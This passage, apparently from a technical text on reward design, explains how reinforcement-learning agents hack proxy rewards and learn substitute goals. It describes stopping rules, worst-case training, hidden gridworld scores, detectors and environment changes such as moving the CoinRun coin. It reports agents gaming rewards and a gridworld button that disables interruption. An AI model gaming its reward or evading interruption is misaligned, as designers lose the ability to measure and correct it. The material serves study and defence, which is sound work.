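In Riverraid, the true reward rose before it fell. This pattern is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain how the pattern arises in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, using the same geometry of visit frequencies.

A simpler version of the cleaning robot example shows how this happens. In each episode, the robot chooses once whether to clean the attic, clean the bedroom or wait. The proxy reward for these choices is 2, 1 and 0, respectively, and the true reward is 1, 2 and 0. The robot starts by choosing at random.

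| Stage | Attic | Bedroom | Wait | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Waiting eliminated | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Proxy maximised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The robot raises the proxy return fastest by waiting less often and choosing the attic more often, which also raises the true return. Once it never waits, it can raise the proxy return further only by giving up the bedroom, which lowers the true return. By the end, its true return is no higher than when it chose at random.

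Training generally starts with the changes that raise the proxy reward fastest. If the proxy and the true reward are broadly aligned, these changes tend to raise the true reward too. Each time the agent reaches a limit on what it can do, training has to change its behavior in a different way to keep raising the proxy, and the new changes may lower the true reward.

This explanation leads to a stopping rule. Let θ be the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the directions of the proxy and the true reward. At 0° they rank all policies identically, and at 180° they rank them in reverse. Training should stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

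[J₁(πᵢ₊₁) − J₁(πᵢ)] / distance between πᵢ and πᵢ₊₁ < sin θ × length of the proxy

The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of change in the agent's visit frequencies. The length of the proxy is the steepest gain possible if the agent meets no limits. In the robot example, the gain is 1.41 in the first stage and 0.71 in the second. The length of the proxy is 1.41 and the angle is 60°, so the threshold is 0.87 × 1.41 = 1.22. The rule stops training when the robot has eliminated waiting, which is when the true return peaks.

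At that point the proxy return is still rising, from 1.67 towards 2. A rule that stops training when the proxy return plateaus would let training continue past the peak, and saving the checkpoint with the highest proxy return would keep the policy that never cleans the bedroom.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the idea on grids, trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The rewards were random numbers, so this figure is a weak guide to rewards that people write. Still, it suggests the problem is common but not universal. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* also cites earlier work that found the same rise and fall in language models trained on learned rewards.

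The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but it lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. Because the rule guards against a fall in any true reward within the angle θ, it often stops while the actual true reward would still have improved.

It also needs information that an engineer may not have. She must estimate how often each policy visits each state and takes each action, which takes a lot of computation and is noisy in a large environment. She must also know an upper limit on the angle. If she believed that the robot's rewards were at most 20° apart, the threshold would be 0.48 and training would run to the end. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward. An engineer who can get many such judgements may do better to plot them during training and stop when they start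 to fall.

### Training against correlated proxies

Another approach is to change what the agent maximises. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train it to do well under the worst true reward consistent with the proxy. They build on a 2025 framework by Laidlaw and colleagues, which starts from a reference policy, an existing way of doing the task. The designer assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the states and actions this policy visits. The trained agent is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

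Laidlaw and colleagues' method, ORPO, maximises the proxy return minus a penalty for visiting states and actions at different rates from the reference policy. Liu and colleagues derive a different penalty from the worst case. They rescale the proxy so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. If P is the new policy's average rescaled proxy reward and D is the chi-squared distance between the two policies' visit frequencies, then

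Improvement in true reward ≥ r·P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

The improvement is measured in standard deviations of the true reward. Subtracting P² removes the penalty for the part of the agent's change that directly follows the proxy, leaving a penalty only for changes in other directions, where the true reward could be very different.

The cleaning robot with three choices also illustrates this. If choosing at random is the reference policy, the correlation between the robot's two rewards is 0.5. For the policy that always cleans the attic, P = 1.22 and D = 2, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.61 − 0.61 = 0. For the policy that cleans the attic two-thirds of the time and the bedroom otherwise, P = 0.82 and D = 0.67. The penalty is then zero, and the guaranteed improvement is 0.41 standard deviations, or a third of a point. An agent that maximises the guarantee therefore chooses the mixed policy,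 where the true return peaks.

Liu and colleagues report that their method had better worst-case returns than ORPO in all five environments they tested. It also had higher average rewards and less variation over a wide range of correlations. A second version, for true rewards that are weighted sums of known features, also beat ORPO in the worst case, and it shows which feature weights would hurt the policy most. The worst-case comparison somewhat favours the new method, which is designed to maximise worst-case return.

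The guarantee holds only if the designer has the right value of r and the agent stays within the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Outside those states and actions, the correlation doesn't limit how low the true reward could be. If the reference boat in CoastRunners had never entered the lagoon, its races would have provided no evidence about the true reward for circling there.

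## Measuring the intended outcome separately from reward

Pan and colleagues could tell which agents were hacking the reward because they had written a second, true reward to compare with the first. An engineer who has only one reward curve needs a separate outcome measure for the same comparison. She has to decide what counts as success, how to score episodes that end early or half succeed, and how many episodes to run.

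### A hidden score in a gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each of its small test environments two scoring functions. The agent trains on the reward function R and never sees the performance function R*, which captures what the designers want. The two functions are identical in some environments but differ in others, where an agent can earn the highest possible reward and still score badly on R*.

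One environment is based on the puzzle game Sokoban. The agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 at every step, without discounting. A box blocks the direct route. The agent can reach the goal in five moves by pushing the box down into a corner, where the box is stuck for good, or in seven by walking round and pushing it sideways, so that it can still be pushed back. R does not depend on where the box ends up, but R* subtracts 10 if the box ends up in a corner and 5 if it ends up against a continuous wall.

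| Behaviour | Reward R | Performance R* |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, box stuck in the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Careful route, box still movable | 43 | 43 |
| No movement for 100 steps | −100 | −100 |

An agent that maximises R takes the direct route, and its curve levels off at 45, the best return available. Under R*, the careful route scores highest. An agent that never moves does no harm, but it scores far below one that traps the box. Leike and colleagues accept this because R* measures both reaching the goal and doing so safely. A designer who wants to know how often the box gets stuck should therefore count that separately.

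Results from the same environment show how a combined score can hide failures. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had language models play in this environment without any training on the task. GPT-5-mini averaged 41.2 on R and 34.8 on R*. There is only one box and the penalty is at most 10, so the average gap of 6.4 means that the box got stuck in at least 64% of episodes, though Çağatan and Zhao do not regard the gap as large. For Qwen3-235B-Thinking the gap was 9.5, which means that the box got stuck in at least 95% of episodes.

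Researchers can also disagree about the hidden score. In another of the gridworlds, an item on the direct path gives 5 points but makes 90% of the agent's later actions random. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) subtracts those 5 points when calculating the hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao use the visible reward to measure safety in this environment, so the same episode can score 5 points more in their study.

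Outside a gridworld, nobody has R* written down. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) asked five experts to independently propose a true objective for each environment in the study. The experts then rated the proposals over three rounds, and a definition needed at least 80% agreement to be accepted. This is a sensible way to catch one person's oversight, but it can't catch one that all five share.

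### Comparing rewards by task completion

Comparing agents trained on different rewards also requires an outcome measure, because their returns are on different scales. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) compared three kinds of reward. The first was each environment's hand-written reward, which they modified for CartPole. They generated the other two from logical formulas describing the task. The Boolean version treats each formula as true or false, while the quantitative version can give reward for partial progress.

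They scored all the agents by task completion, a number from 0 to 1 that the software computes at the last step of each episode and never shows to the agent. The table gives the average for five of their tasks.

| Task | Hand-written reward | Boolean | Quantitative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum (swing up and balance) | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
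| Mountain Car (drive up a steep hill) | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Frozen Lake (cross a grid with holes) | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Conveyor Belt (rescue a vase) | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |

Adalat and Belardinelli also tested whether the rewards had plateaued, which they took as a sign of convergence. In Acrobot, the Boolean reward passed the test, although the agents trained on it completed only 4.8% of the task. The hand-written reward never passed, although its agents completed 99.1%. The results in Pendulum followed the same pattern. An engineer who relied on the plateau test would have accepted the worst agents in both tasks.

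The reported times to convergence are less reliable. The convergence test requires at least five intervals of 32 episodes, yet the paper reports an average time to convergence of 11 episodes for one reward in a taxi game. The completion figures do not depend on this test, but they are averaged over every training episode, so they mix results from early policies with those from the final one.

The measure also overlaps with the rewards. In CartPole, for example, task completion is the average of the pole's uprightness and the cart's position, and the quantitative reward uses both. If the designers forgot to include something in the reward, such as how violently the cart moves, it is missing from the outcome measure too.

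### What counts as a success

A success rate depends on how the policy is tested and how success is judged. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained robots on rewards from a model that watches video of the robot and estimates its progress towards a goal described in words. To measure success, the researchers periodically tested the current policy with exploration turned off, usually for 20 episodes in simulation or 10 on a real robot. Simulators or external measurements determined whether the robot had succeeded, and neither the policy nor the reward model received this information.

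An episode counted as a success if the robot met the condition at any step. On the real robot, picking up a can required only a visible lift at some point. The rule for pushing a can to a cube was stricter, since the can had to end up within 1 cm of the cube.

A measured success rate can depend heavily on whether the condition may be met at any step or must hold at the last one. Suppose a robot lifts a can in eight of ten episodes but drops it before the end in five of those eight. Its success rate is 80% under the first rule and 30% under the second. The first rule also becomes easier to satisfy as episodes get longer. If a randomly moving arm has a 1% chance of meeting the condition at each step, it succeeds in 18% of 20-step episodes and 63% of 100-step episodes. The engineer should therefore score a random policy by the same rule for comparison.

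Scoring only the last step can be too strict, for instance if the robot does the job and then disturbs the object because the episode continues. A compromise is to require the condition to hold for a fixed time, such as ten consecutive steps. The best rule depends on the job. A robot that presses a button needs to succeed only for a moment, but one that stacks plates must leave them standing.

The success rate also depends on how the engineer counts aborted episodes. Suppose a safety driver takes over from a self-driving car in 30 trips out of 100, and the car completes 63 of the other 70. Its success rate is 90% if the engineer drops the aborted trips and 63% if she counts them as failures. She should count an aborted trip as a failure when the car's behaviour could have caused the takeover, and she should set this rule before she sees the results.

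It is sometimes right to leave some episodes out of the average. In one of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, a tile interrupts the agent half the time and holds it there until the episode ends. The agent can earn more reward by first pressing a button that disables the interruption. The designers want it to ignore the button, so R* counts only episodes without an interruption. In Çağatan and Zhao's tests, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had an average R* of 41.3 and an average visible reward of −1.6.

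Partial credit gives more information than a yes-or-no score, but it can give very different episodes the same number. In Adalat and Belardinelli's version of CartPole, the cart should also move to a target 2 units to the right. An agent that balances the pole in the centre gets full marks for balance and none for position, for a total of 50%. An agent that drops the pole on reaching the target also gets 50%. It is safer to log the two parts separately and combine them only when a decision requires a single number.

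An outcome measure can also help explain a failure. Schroeder and colleagues compared the highest progress that the reward model reported in each episode with the highest true reward. If reported progress was high but true reward was low, the robot had learned to fool the model, and the remedy is a reward that is harder to fool. If both were low, the reward had been too weak or noisy to learn from, and the robot needs a reward that gives clearer guidance. Failures were mostly of the first kind when GPT-5 or Gemini models supplied the reward, and mostly of the second kind with SOLE-R1.

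### How many clean episodes are enough

Success rates from 10 or 20 episodes are imprecise. With five successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 81%. The real-robot results of Schroeder and colleagues warrant caution for this reason and because they come from a single training seed.

When failures are rare, the engineer may not see any at all. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 0.05:

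(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This agrees with the earlier figure of 299 successes for a 1% failure rate. After 20 episodes without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 15%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

If she sees one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so she needs about 475 episodes to support the same 1% claim. With two failures, the bound is about 6.3/n. She should not discard the failed test and start again until she gets 300 clean episodes, because even a bad agent will pass eventually, as with repeated tests against a reward threshold.

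The episodes must also be independent, so repeats of the same few starting states don't count. They must also resemble the conditions in which the agent will be used. If none of the 300 episodes includes rain, the bound doesn't apply to the agent's performance in rain.

### Ranking trajectories before training

An engineer can find some faults in a reward before training an agent by writing down a few trajectories whose correct order is obvious, adding up the reward for each, and checking that the totals match that order. This check would have caught the fault in the earlier example, where the reward was 500 for stalling and 200 for finishing.

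Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied this check to published work in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They compared three trajectories that nearly everyone would rank in this order, from best to worst: a car that completes its trip, a car that stands still, and a car that crashes. Most of the published rewards they could check this way gave the crash a higher return than standing still.

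A reward can rank the three correctly and still tolerate far too many crashes. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated the crash probability at which a reward is indifferent between driving and standing still. If G is the return of each trajectory, this probability p satisfies

(1 − p) × G(success) + p × G(crash) = G(standing still)

which gives

p = [G(success) − G(standing still)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

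Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-kilometre trip earns 100, standing still earns 0 and a crash earns −900. These rewards rank the outcomes correctly, but the break-even crash probability is p = 100/1,000 = 0.1. A car that crashes on one trip in ten earns the same average reward as a parked car, and one that crashes on one trip in eleven earns more. To lower the break-even rate to one crash in 500,000 trips, the designer would have to set the crash reward at about −50 million.

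Knox and colleagues converted the accepted probabilities into kilometres per crash and compared them with human driving. Every reward they analysed would allow crashes far more often than their estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. The trained cars would not necessarily drive this badly, because under any of these rewards a trip without a crash still earns more than a trip with one. But when avoiding crashes requires giving up something else that is rewarded, such as speed, the agent trades the two at a rate that no passenger would accept.

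The check covers only the trajectories somebody thinks of. In CoastRunners, the team would have had to imagine a boat circling in the lagoon. But once an agent has found such a trick, the engineer can add it to the list and test every later version of the reward against it with almost no effort.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A designer with two complete reward functions, such as a learned one and a trusted reference, can compare them without training an agent. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping changes the numbers but not the ranking of policies.

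Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores such changes. It first replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the average is over states S and S′ and actions A drawn from fixed distributions. If R consists only of a potential-based bonus, every term cancels and the result is zero. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

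The cleaning robot that chooses once between the attic, the bedroom and waiting shows what such a number leaves out. The table weights all three choices equally and adds a second proxy.

| Reward | Attic | Bedroom | Wait | EPIC distance from true reward | Best choice under this reward | True reward of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Bedroom | 2 |
| First proxy | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Attic | 1 |
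| Second proxy | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Bedroom | 2 |

Both proxies are equally far from the true reward, but only a robot that maximises the second makes the best choice.

EPIC also ignores how the environment responds to actions, so its result can depend on transitions that never happen. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) proposed a family of distances that use the environment's transition probabilities, and proved that these distances give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from optimising one reward in place of the other. A worst-case bound still doesn't predict what a particular agent will do. In the robot example, both proxies are at the same angle to the true reward, so STARC cannot separate them either.

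The larger obstacle is that both methods require the true reward as a function that software can evaluate on any transition. A designer who had such a function would usually train the agent on it. The distances are most useful in research, where the true reward is known, and for checking whether a new version of a reward differs much from the previous one.

### Automatic detectors

Pan and colleagues tried to detect reward hacking without access to the true reward. Their detectors start from a trusted policy, such as one from a smaller network that behaves acceptably. They run the new policy, measure how much its actions differ from the trusted policy's, and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. Performance ranged from fairly good to little better than chance depending on the task, and no detector was best on every task. This method can also flag a policy that differs from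 the trusted one because it is better.

Shihab and colleagues built a set of six detectors and tested them on Atari games, simulated robots, grids and environments of their own. Each looks for a different sign:

- The ratio of training reward to the true objective departs from its normal value.
- The correlation between the two falls by more than 0.5.
- The sequence of actions is unusual compared with normal episodes.
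- The pattern of rewards within the episode is anomalous.
- The score is far outside the usual range.
- Something has interfered with the code that computes the reward.

Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and judged 21.3% of them to contain reward hacking. On these episodes, the combined detectors caught 81.7% of the hacked ones (recall), and 78.4% of their alarms were correct (precision). If those rates held across the whole labelled set, the detectors would miss about 84 of the 459 hacked episodes and raise about 103 false alarms.

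Precision would be much lower for an agent that rarely hacks its reward. The detectors raised 103 false alarms on about 1,700 normal episodes, a rate of 6%. At that rate, if 1% of 10,000 episodes were hacked, the detectors would raise about 82 correct alarms and 600 false ones, so about one alarm in eight would be correct. They could still help an engineer choose which episodes to watch.

The first two detectors need the true objective, and removing either one reduced performance more than removing any other detector. So the system works best when the engineer already has an outcome measure, which she could plot directly. Shihab and colleagues also analyse 13,091 episodes without expert labels, counting an episode as hacked if at least three detectors agree. They acknowledge that this is circular and report no accuracy figures for that set. They also give two different values, 0.808 and 0.863,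 for the probability that the combined system ranks a hacked episode above a normal one, so small differences between their methods probably should not carry much weight.

Detectors that look for unusual scores or actions can also miss a trick that the agent uses in every episode, because the trick has become normal. If an engineer set the normal range from the CoastRunners agent's late training, circling in the lagoon would fall within that range.

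### Watching the episodes

Human review can catch failures that nobody defined in advance, and it can show that a model scored well for the wrong reason. When Çağatan and Zhao read the records of Qwen3-235B-Thinking in the interruption environment, they found that the model had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked onto the tile and, when the interruption came, concluded that it must have picked the object up. The high hidden score correctly reflected that the model had not avoided interruption, but it was not evidence that the model would accept interruption if it understood what the tile did.

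The engineer should watch a random sample of episodes, which gives a fair estimate of how often something happens, and also the highest-scoring episodes, which are the most likely to contain an exploit. In the Q*bert tests, 8 of 30 games had very high scores because of the bug. Someone who watched five random games would have had an 18% chance of missing all eight, but the top-scoring game would have shown the bug. Episodes that a detector flags, or in which reward and outcome disagree, are also worth watching. The engineer should estimate the failure rate from the random sample alone.

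Reviewers need a written definition of success and should not see the reward, because a high reward may influence their judgement. At least two people should judge some of the same episodes. Shihab and colleagues' three experts had an agreement score of 0.847, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If agreement is low, the definition of success is probably too vague to automate.

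A review is more useful when it sorts failures by cause. Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 episodes by hand and gave each failure one main cause. With SOLE-R1, the most common cause was failing to detect a brief event, such as the gripper's first contact with an object (34%). With GPT-5, it was detecting a success that had not happened (42%, against 9% for SOLE-R1). Reviewers need better evidence than the reward model had, as in the case of the robot hand that hid an object from the camera.

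### When the outcome measure wears out

An outcome measure is also a proxy. Success at some step of an episode, for example, doesn't guarantee that the can ends up on the shelf, and even experts can leave something out when they define a measure. If nobody acts on the measure, its flaws only make it somewhat inaccurate. But once the engineer uses it to choose checkpoints, settings or rewards, she selects for agents that score well on it, including those that score well because of its flaws.

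Part of the resulting error is luck in the best checkpoint's score, and testing that checkpoint on new episodes removes it, as it did for average reward. The rest remains because the robot can meet the lifting condition without holding on to the can. Suppose one checkpoint has learned to knock the can into the air, so it meets the condition in 95% of episodes but holds on to the can in only 10%. The engineer chooses it for its high score, and its measured success rate stays near 95% however many new episodes she runs. She would need a different measure, such as whether the robot is still holding the can ten seconds later.

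Engineers usually respond by keeping a final measure that they don't use for training or selection. It should use new episodes and, where possible, different evidence from the earlier measures. For example, an engineer could train on the video model's estimates, choose checkpoints by the simulator's success signal, and then have people inspect where the objects ended up. If the agent does well on the simulator's signal but badly on the inspection, she has probably selected for a flaw in the signal.

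A final measure stays independent only while its results do not influence the agent. If the agent fails and the engineer changes the reward in response, the next result will be slightly less trustworthy. The measure loses its value much more slowly than a training reward would, because she may consult it a few dozen times while the learning algorithm uses the reward millions of times. For a low-stakes simulated task, she can probably reuse the measure for a while and watch for a growing gap between it and human judgement. Where a failure could injure somebody, she should prepare several final tests in advance and retire each one after it has led to a change.

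## Changing the environment to see which goal was learned

An outcome measure can show that an agent does its job in the environment where it was evaluated, but the agent may have learned something that works only there. To find out, the engineer has to change the environment so that pursuing the intended goal requires different behaviour from pursuing its likely substitutes.

### Two goals with the same return

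In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Its only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which ends the episode. If the coin is always against the wall at the right-hand end, the agent could learn to reach either the coin or the right-hand end, and both goals would produce the same behaviour.

In every training episode, the agent reaches either both the coin and the end of the level or neither. If we scored the episodes for reaching the end instead of the coin, each return would therefore still be 10 or 0, as before. The mean, spread and maximum of the returns would not change, and neither would the learning curve or the success rate. Even someone who watched every training episode could not tell the two goals apart, because the agent never reaches one without the other.

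Bayes' rule gives the same result. Suppose the engineer wants the odds that her agent is a coin-seeker and not an end-seeker:

Odds after watching = odds before × P(episodes | coin-seeker) / P(episodes | end-seeker)

On training levels the last fraction is 1, so even a million episodes don't change the odds. The odds depend only on which goal the learning algorithm tends to learn. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) expect the algorithm to favour substitute goals that use simpler features than the intended goal or give more frequent feedback. Moving right, for example, is probably easier to learn than recognising a coin.

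Testing the agent on a few levels with the coin moved can show which goal it learned. Suppose a coin-seeker collects the moved coin in 98% of levels, and an end-seeker reaches it by accident in 30%. One miss then divides the odds that the agent is a coin-seeker by 35, while one hit multiplies them by only 3.3. If the engineer runs ten levels and requires at least eight coins, a coin-seeker passes more than 99% of the time and an end-seeker about 0.2% of the time. Ten levels is far fewer than the 299 clean episodes she needs to rule out a 1% failure rate, though the hard part is thinking of moving the coin.

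### What agents did when the coin moved

Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels, always with the coin at the end. When the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable place, the agents generally still ran to the end of the level, avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way.

The paper shows the miss rate in a graph but doesn't state the number. The graph also shows how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Without this baseline, accidental contact could look like partial success. The trained agents missed the coin less often than the baseline, so they may not have been completely indifferent to it.

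The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents miss the coin much less often, and doing it in more levels helped further.

These levels would barely change the reward curve. If 2% of levels are random, an end-seeker that touches a misplaced coin 30% of the time and never dies averages 9.86, compared with 10 for a perfect coin-seeker. On the random levels alone, the end-seeker averages 3 and the coin-seeker 10. An engineer who adds such levels should therefore log the returns from them separately.

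The variation probably also needs to be wide. In a second game, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept going to that corner after the cheese moved. Langosco and colleagues then retrained it with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner. Larger regions improved its results in fully random mazes, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. So agents can learn a substitute goal even when it earns less reward than the intended one. If both goals earn the same reward, nobody can detect the mistake from the returns.

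In a third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

Some tests can't show whether an agent learned the right goal until the designers specify what they wanted. One group of mice learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward had never determined whether colour or shape mattered, so whether the mice had learned the right goal depends on whether the designers wanted yellow objects or lines.

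Moving the coin also doesn't show which substitute goal the agent learned. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall behind the coin or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar failure in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. In training, the agent learned to follow an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order. When the researchers substituted a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept receiving penalties, although its observations included its past rewards.

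The change can be as simple as a longer episode. In one of Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent earns reward for eating apples, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields that destroy them. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around during training. In 200-step episodes, these agents kept collecting shields after most of the monsters were gone, and they ate fewer apples than agents trained on long episodes. Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem.

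An agent can also change its own environment. In another gridworld, the agent earns reward for chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when few remain. As the agent got better at chopping, its average reward rose to a peak. It then usually cut down every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. An engineer who stopped training at the peak would have kept a policy that destroys its own source of reward.

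### Predicting the goal from the training history

These examples show that agents can learn substitute goals, but an engineer can't predict much from them about which substitute an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026) studied this question in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using small mazes that contained coloured shapes. An agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching its goal object, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 at every other step. Some agents trained on one goal, and others trained on two goals in sequence.

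For their main analysis of behaviour, Brown and Young used 108 agents, 12 with one goal and 96 with two. They later added 190 agents that had trained with a second, worthless object in some of their mazes. They tested every agent for 100 episodes on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, which included colours and shapes the agent had never seen. In each episode they recorded which object the agent reached first, if any.

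To find out whether an agent's choices were consistent, they gave each object a score, as in chess ratings. If the scores of two objects are V₁ and V₂, then

Probability of choosing the first = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V₁ − V₂)/400))

A lead of 200 points, for example, means a 76% chance. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores identified the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs that were not near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly stable preferences, even though their training had not required them to rank unfamiliar objects consistently.

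Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour, but not always. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence. The mice that chose the yellow gem over the red line also followed colour, so it isn't safe to assume that agents will prefer shape in a new task.

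Agents also kept some preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought out blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, agents preferred that feature more strongly and the new feature less strongly. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

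Brown and Young explain these effects with a model they call latent policy gradients. A simplified version has one value for each colour and shape, and an object is worth the sum of its two values. Training on a goal raises the values of its two features until they add up to a fixed target. Suppose the target is 2, every value starts at 0, and the two values always rise by the same amount.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
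|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

When the third agent starts its second stage, the red cross is already worth 1 because of its colour. Training has to add only 1 more, and half of that goes to its colour rather than its shape. The agent therefore ends up valuing diamonds above crosses, although a cross was its most recent goal. Given a choice between a blue diamond and a blue cross, it would pick the diamond about 62% of the time.

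The full model also lets some features gain value faster than others. In the version fitted to all the agents, the strengths were 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for a diamond. Shape therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the value of a red cross but less than half of the value of a red diamond. This matches the preferences of the two agents trained on those objects.

The fitted model picked the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, or 79.0% when Brown and Young left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures come from the data they used to fit the model. When they held out a quarter of the training histories at a time and tested the model on those, the error rose only from 0.151 to 0.153. Random guessing had an error of 0.368, and the best possible fit with one score per object had an error of 0.092. A model fitted only to agents with one goal also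 predicted the agents with two goals much better than chance.

The order of the goals mattered less overall than it might appear from the table. A version of the model that ignored order had an error of 0.153 on the full data, nearly as low as the original's. A version that used only the most recent goal had a much higher error, 0.204. The evidence is also narrow, since Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed and used one type of network and one kind of maze.

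The most useful finding for an engineer may be that old goals persist. If she retrains an existing agent on a new task, its reward may drop and then recover quickly, as it often did in these experiments. The recovered reward curve would not show that the agent still pursues the old goal when it can. She should therefore include both the old and new goals in some of the test environments.

### Making the game easier

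A change to the environment can also make the task harder, and that alone may explain a drop in an agent's score. Blüml and colleagues avoid this problem with HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on Atari games, most of which are as easy as the original game or easier. A player who had learned the game properly should do at least as well on those variations. They create the variations by overwriting values in the game's memory while it runs.

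In Pong, for example, the computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. An agent can track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball and still return nearly every shot. In HackAtari's variation, the opponent stands still while the ball is travelling towards the agent. The ball moves as before, and the opponent should be easier to beat.

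A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's. For five of the six types of agent, the score fell from between 5 and 20 to between −13 and −18. An agent trained with PPO, for example, dropped from 18 to −15. The sixth type, trained with a distributed method called IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6. The shortcut was therefore common, but an agent could learn to play while relying on it less.

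Altogether, Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 games, with one to four variations of each. Every type of agent did significantly worse on the variations overall. They compare scores with random play, because a variation can change how many points a random player gets. If A and R are the scores of the agent and of random play in the original game, and A′ and R′ are the scores in the variation, the change is

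[(A′ − R′) − (A − R)] / |A − R|

Random play scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong. Measured from that baseline, the PPO agent's score falls from 38.6 to 5.6, a drop of 85%, and the IMPALA agent's score falls by 10%.

To check that the variations were no harder, Blüml and colleagues had people play 15 of the games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played its variation for 15. The analysis covers 128 of the 160 people who completed the study, after exclusions for reasons such as technical problems or giving up. The paper's results section gives the number of participants as 134, with no explanation for the difference. Either way, there were only about nine people per game.

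People improved on 13 of the 15 games, and on 11 of them by a lot. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15. The table gives the original score, then the score in the variation.

| Game and variation | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
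| Frostbite, ice floes still and aligned | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

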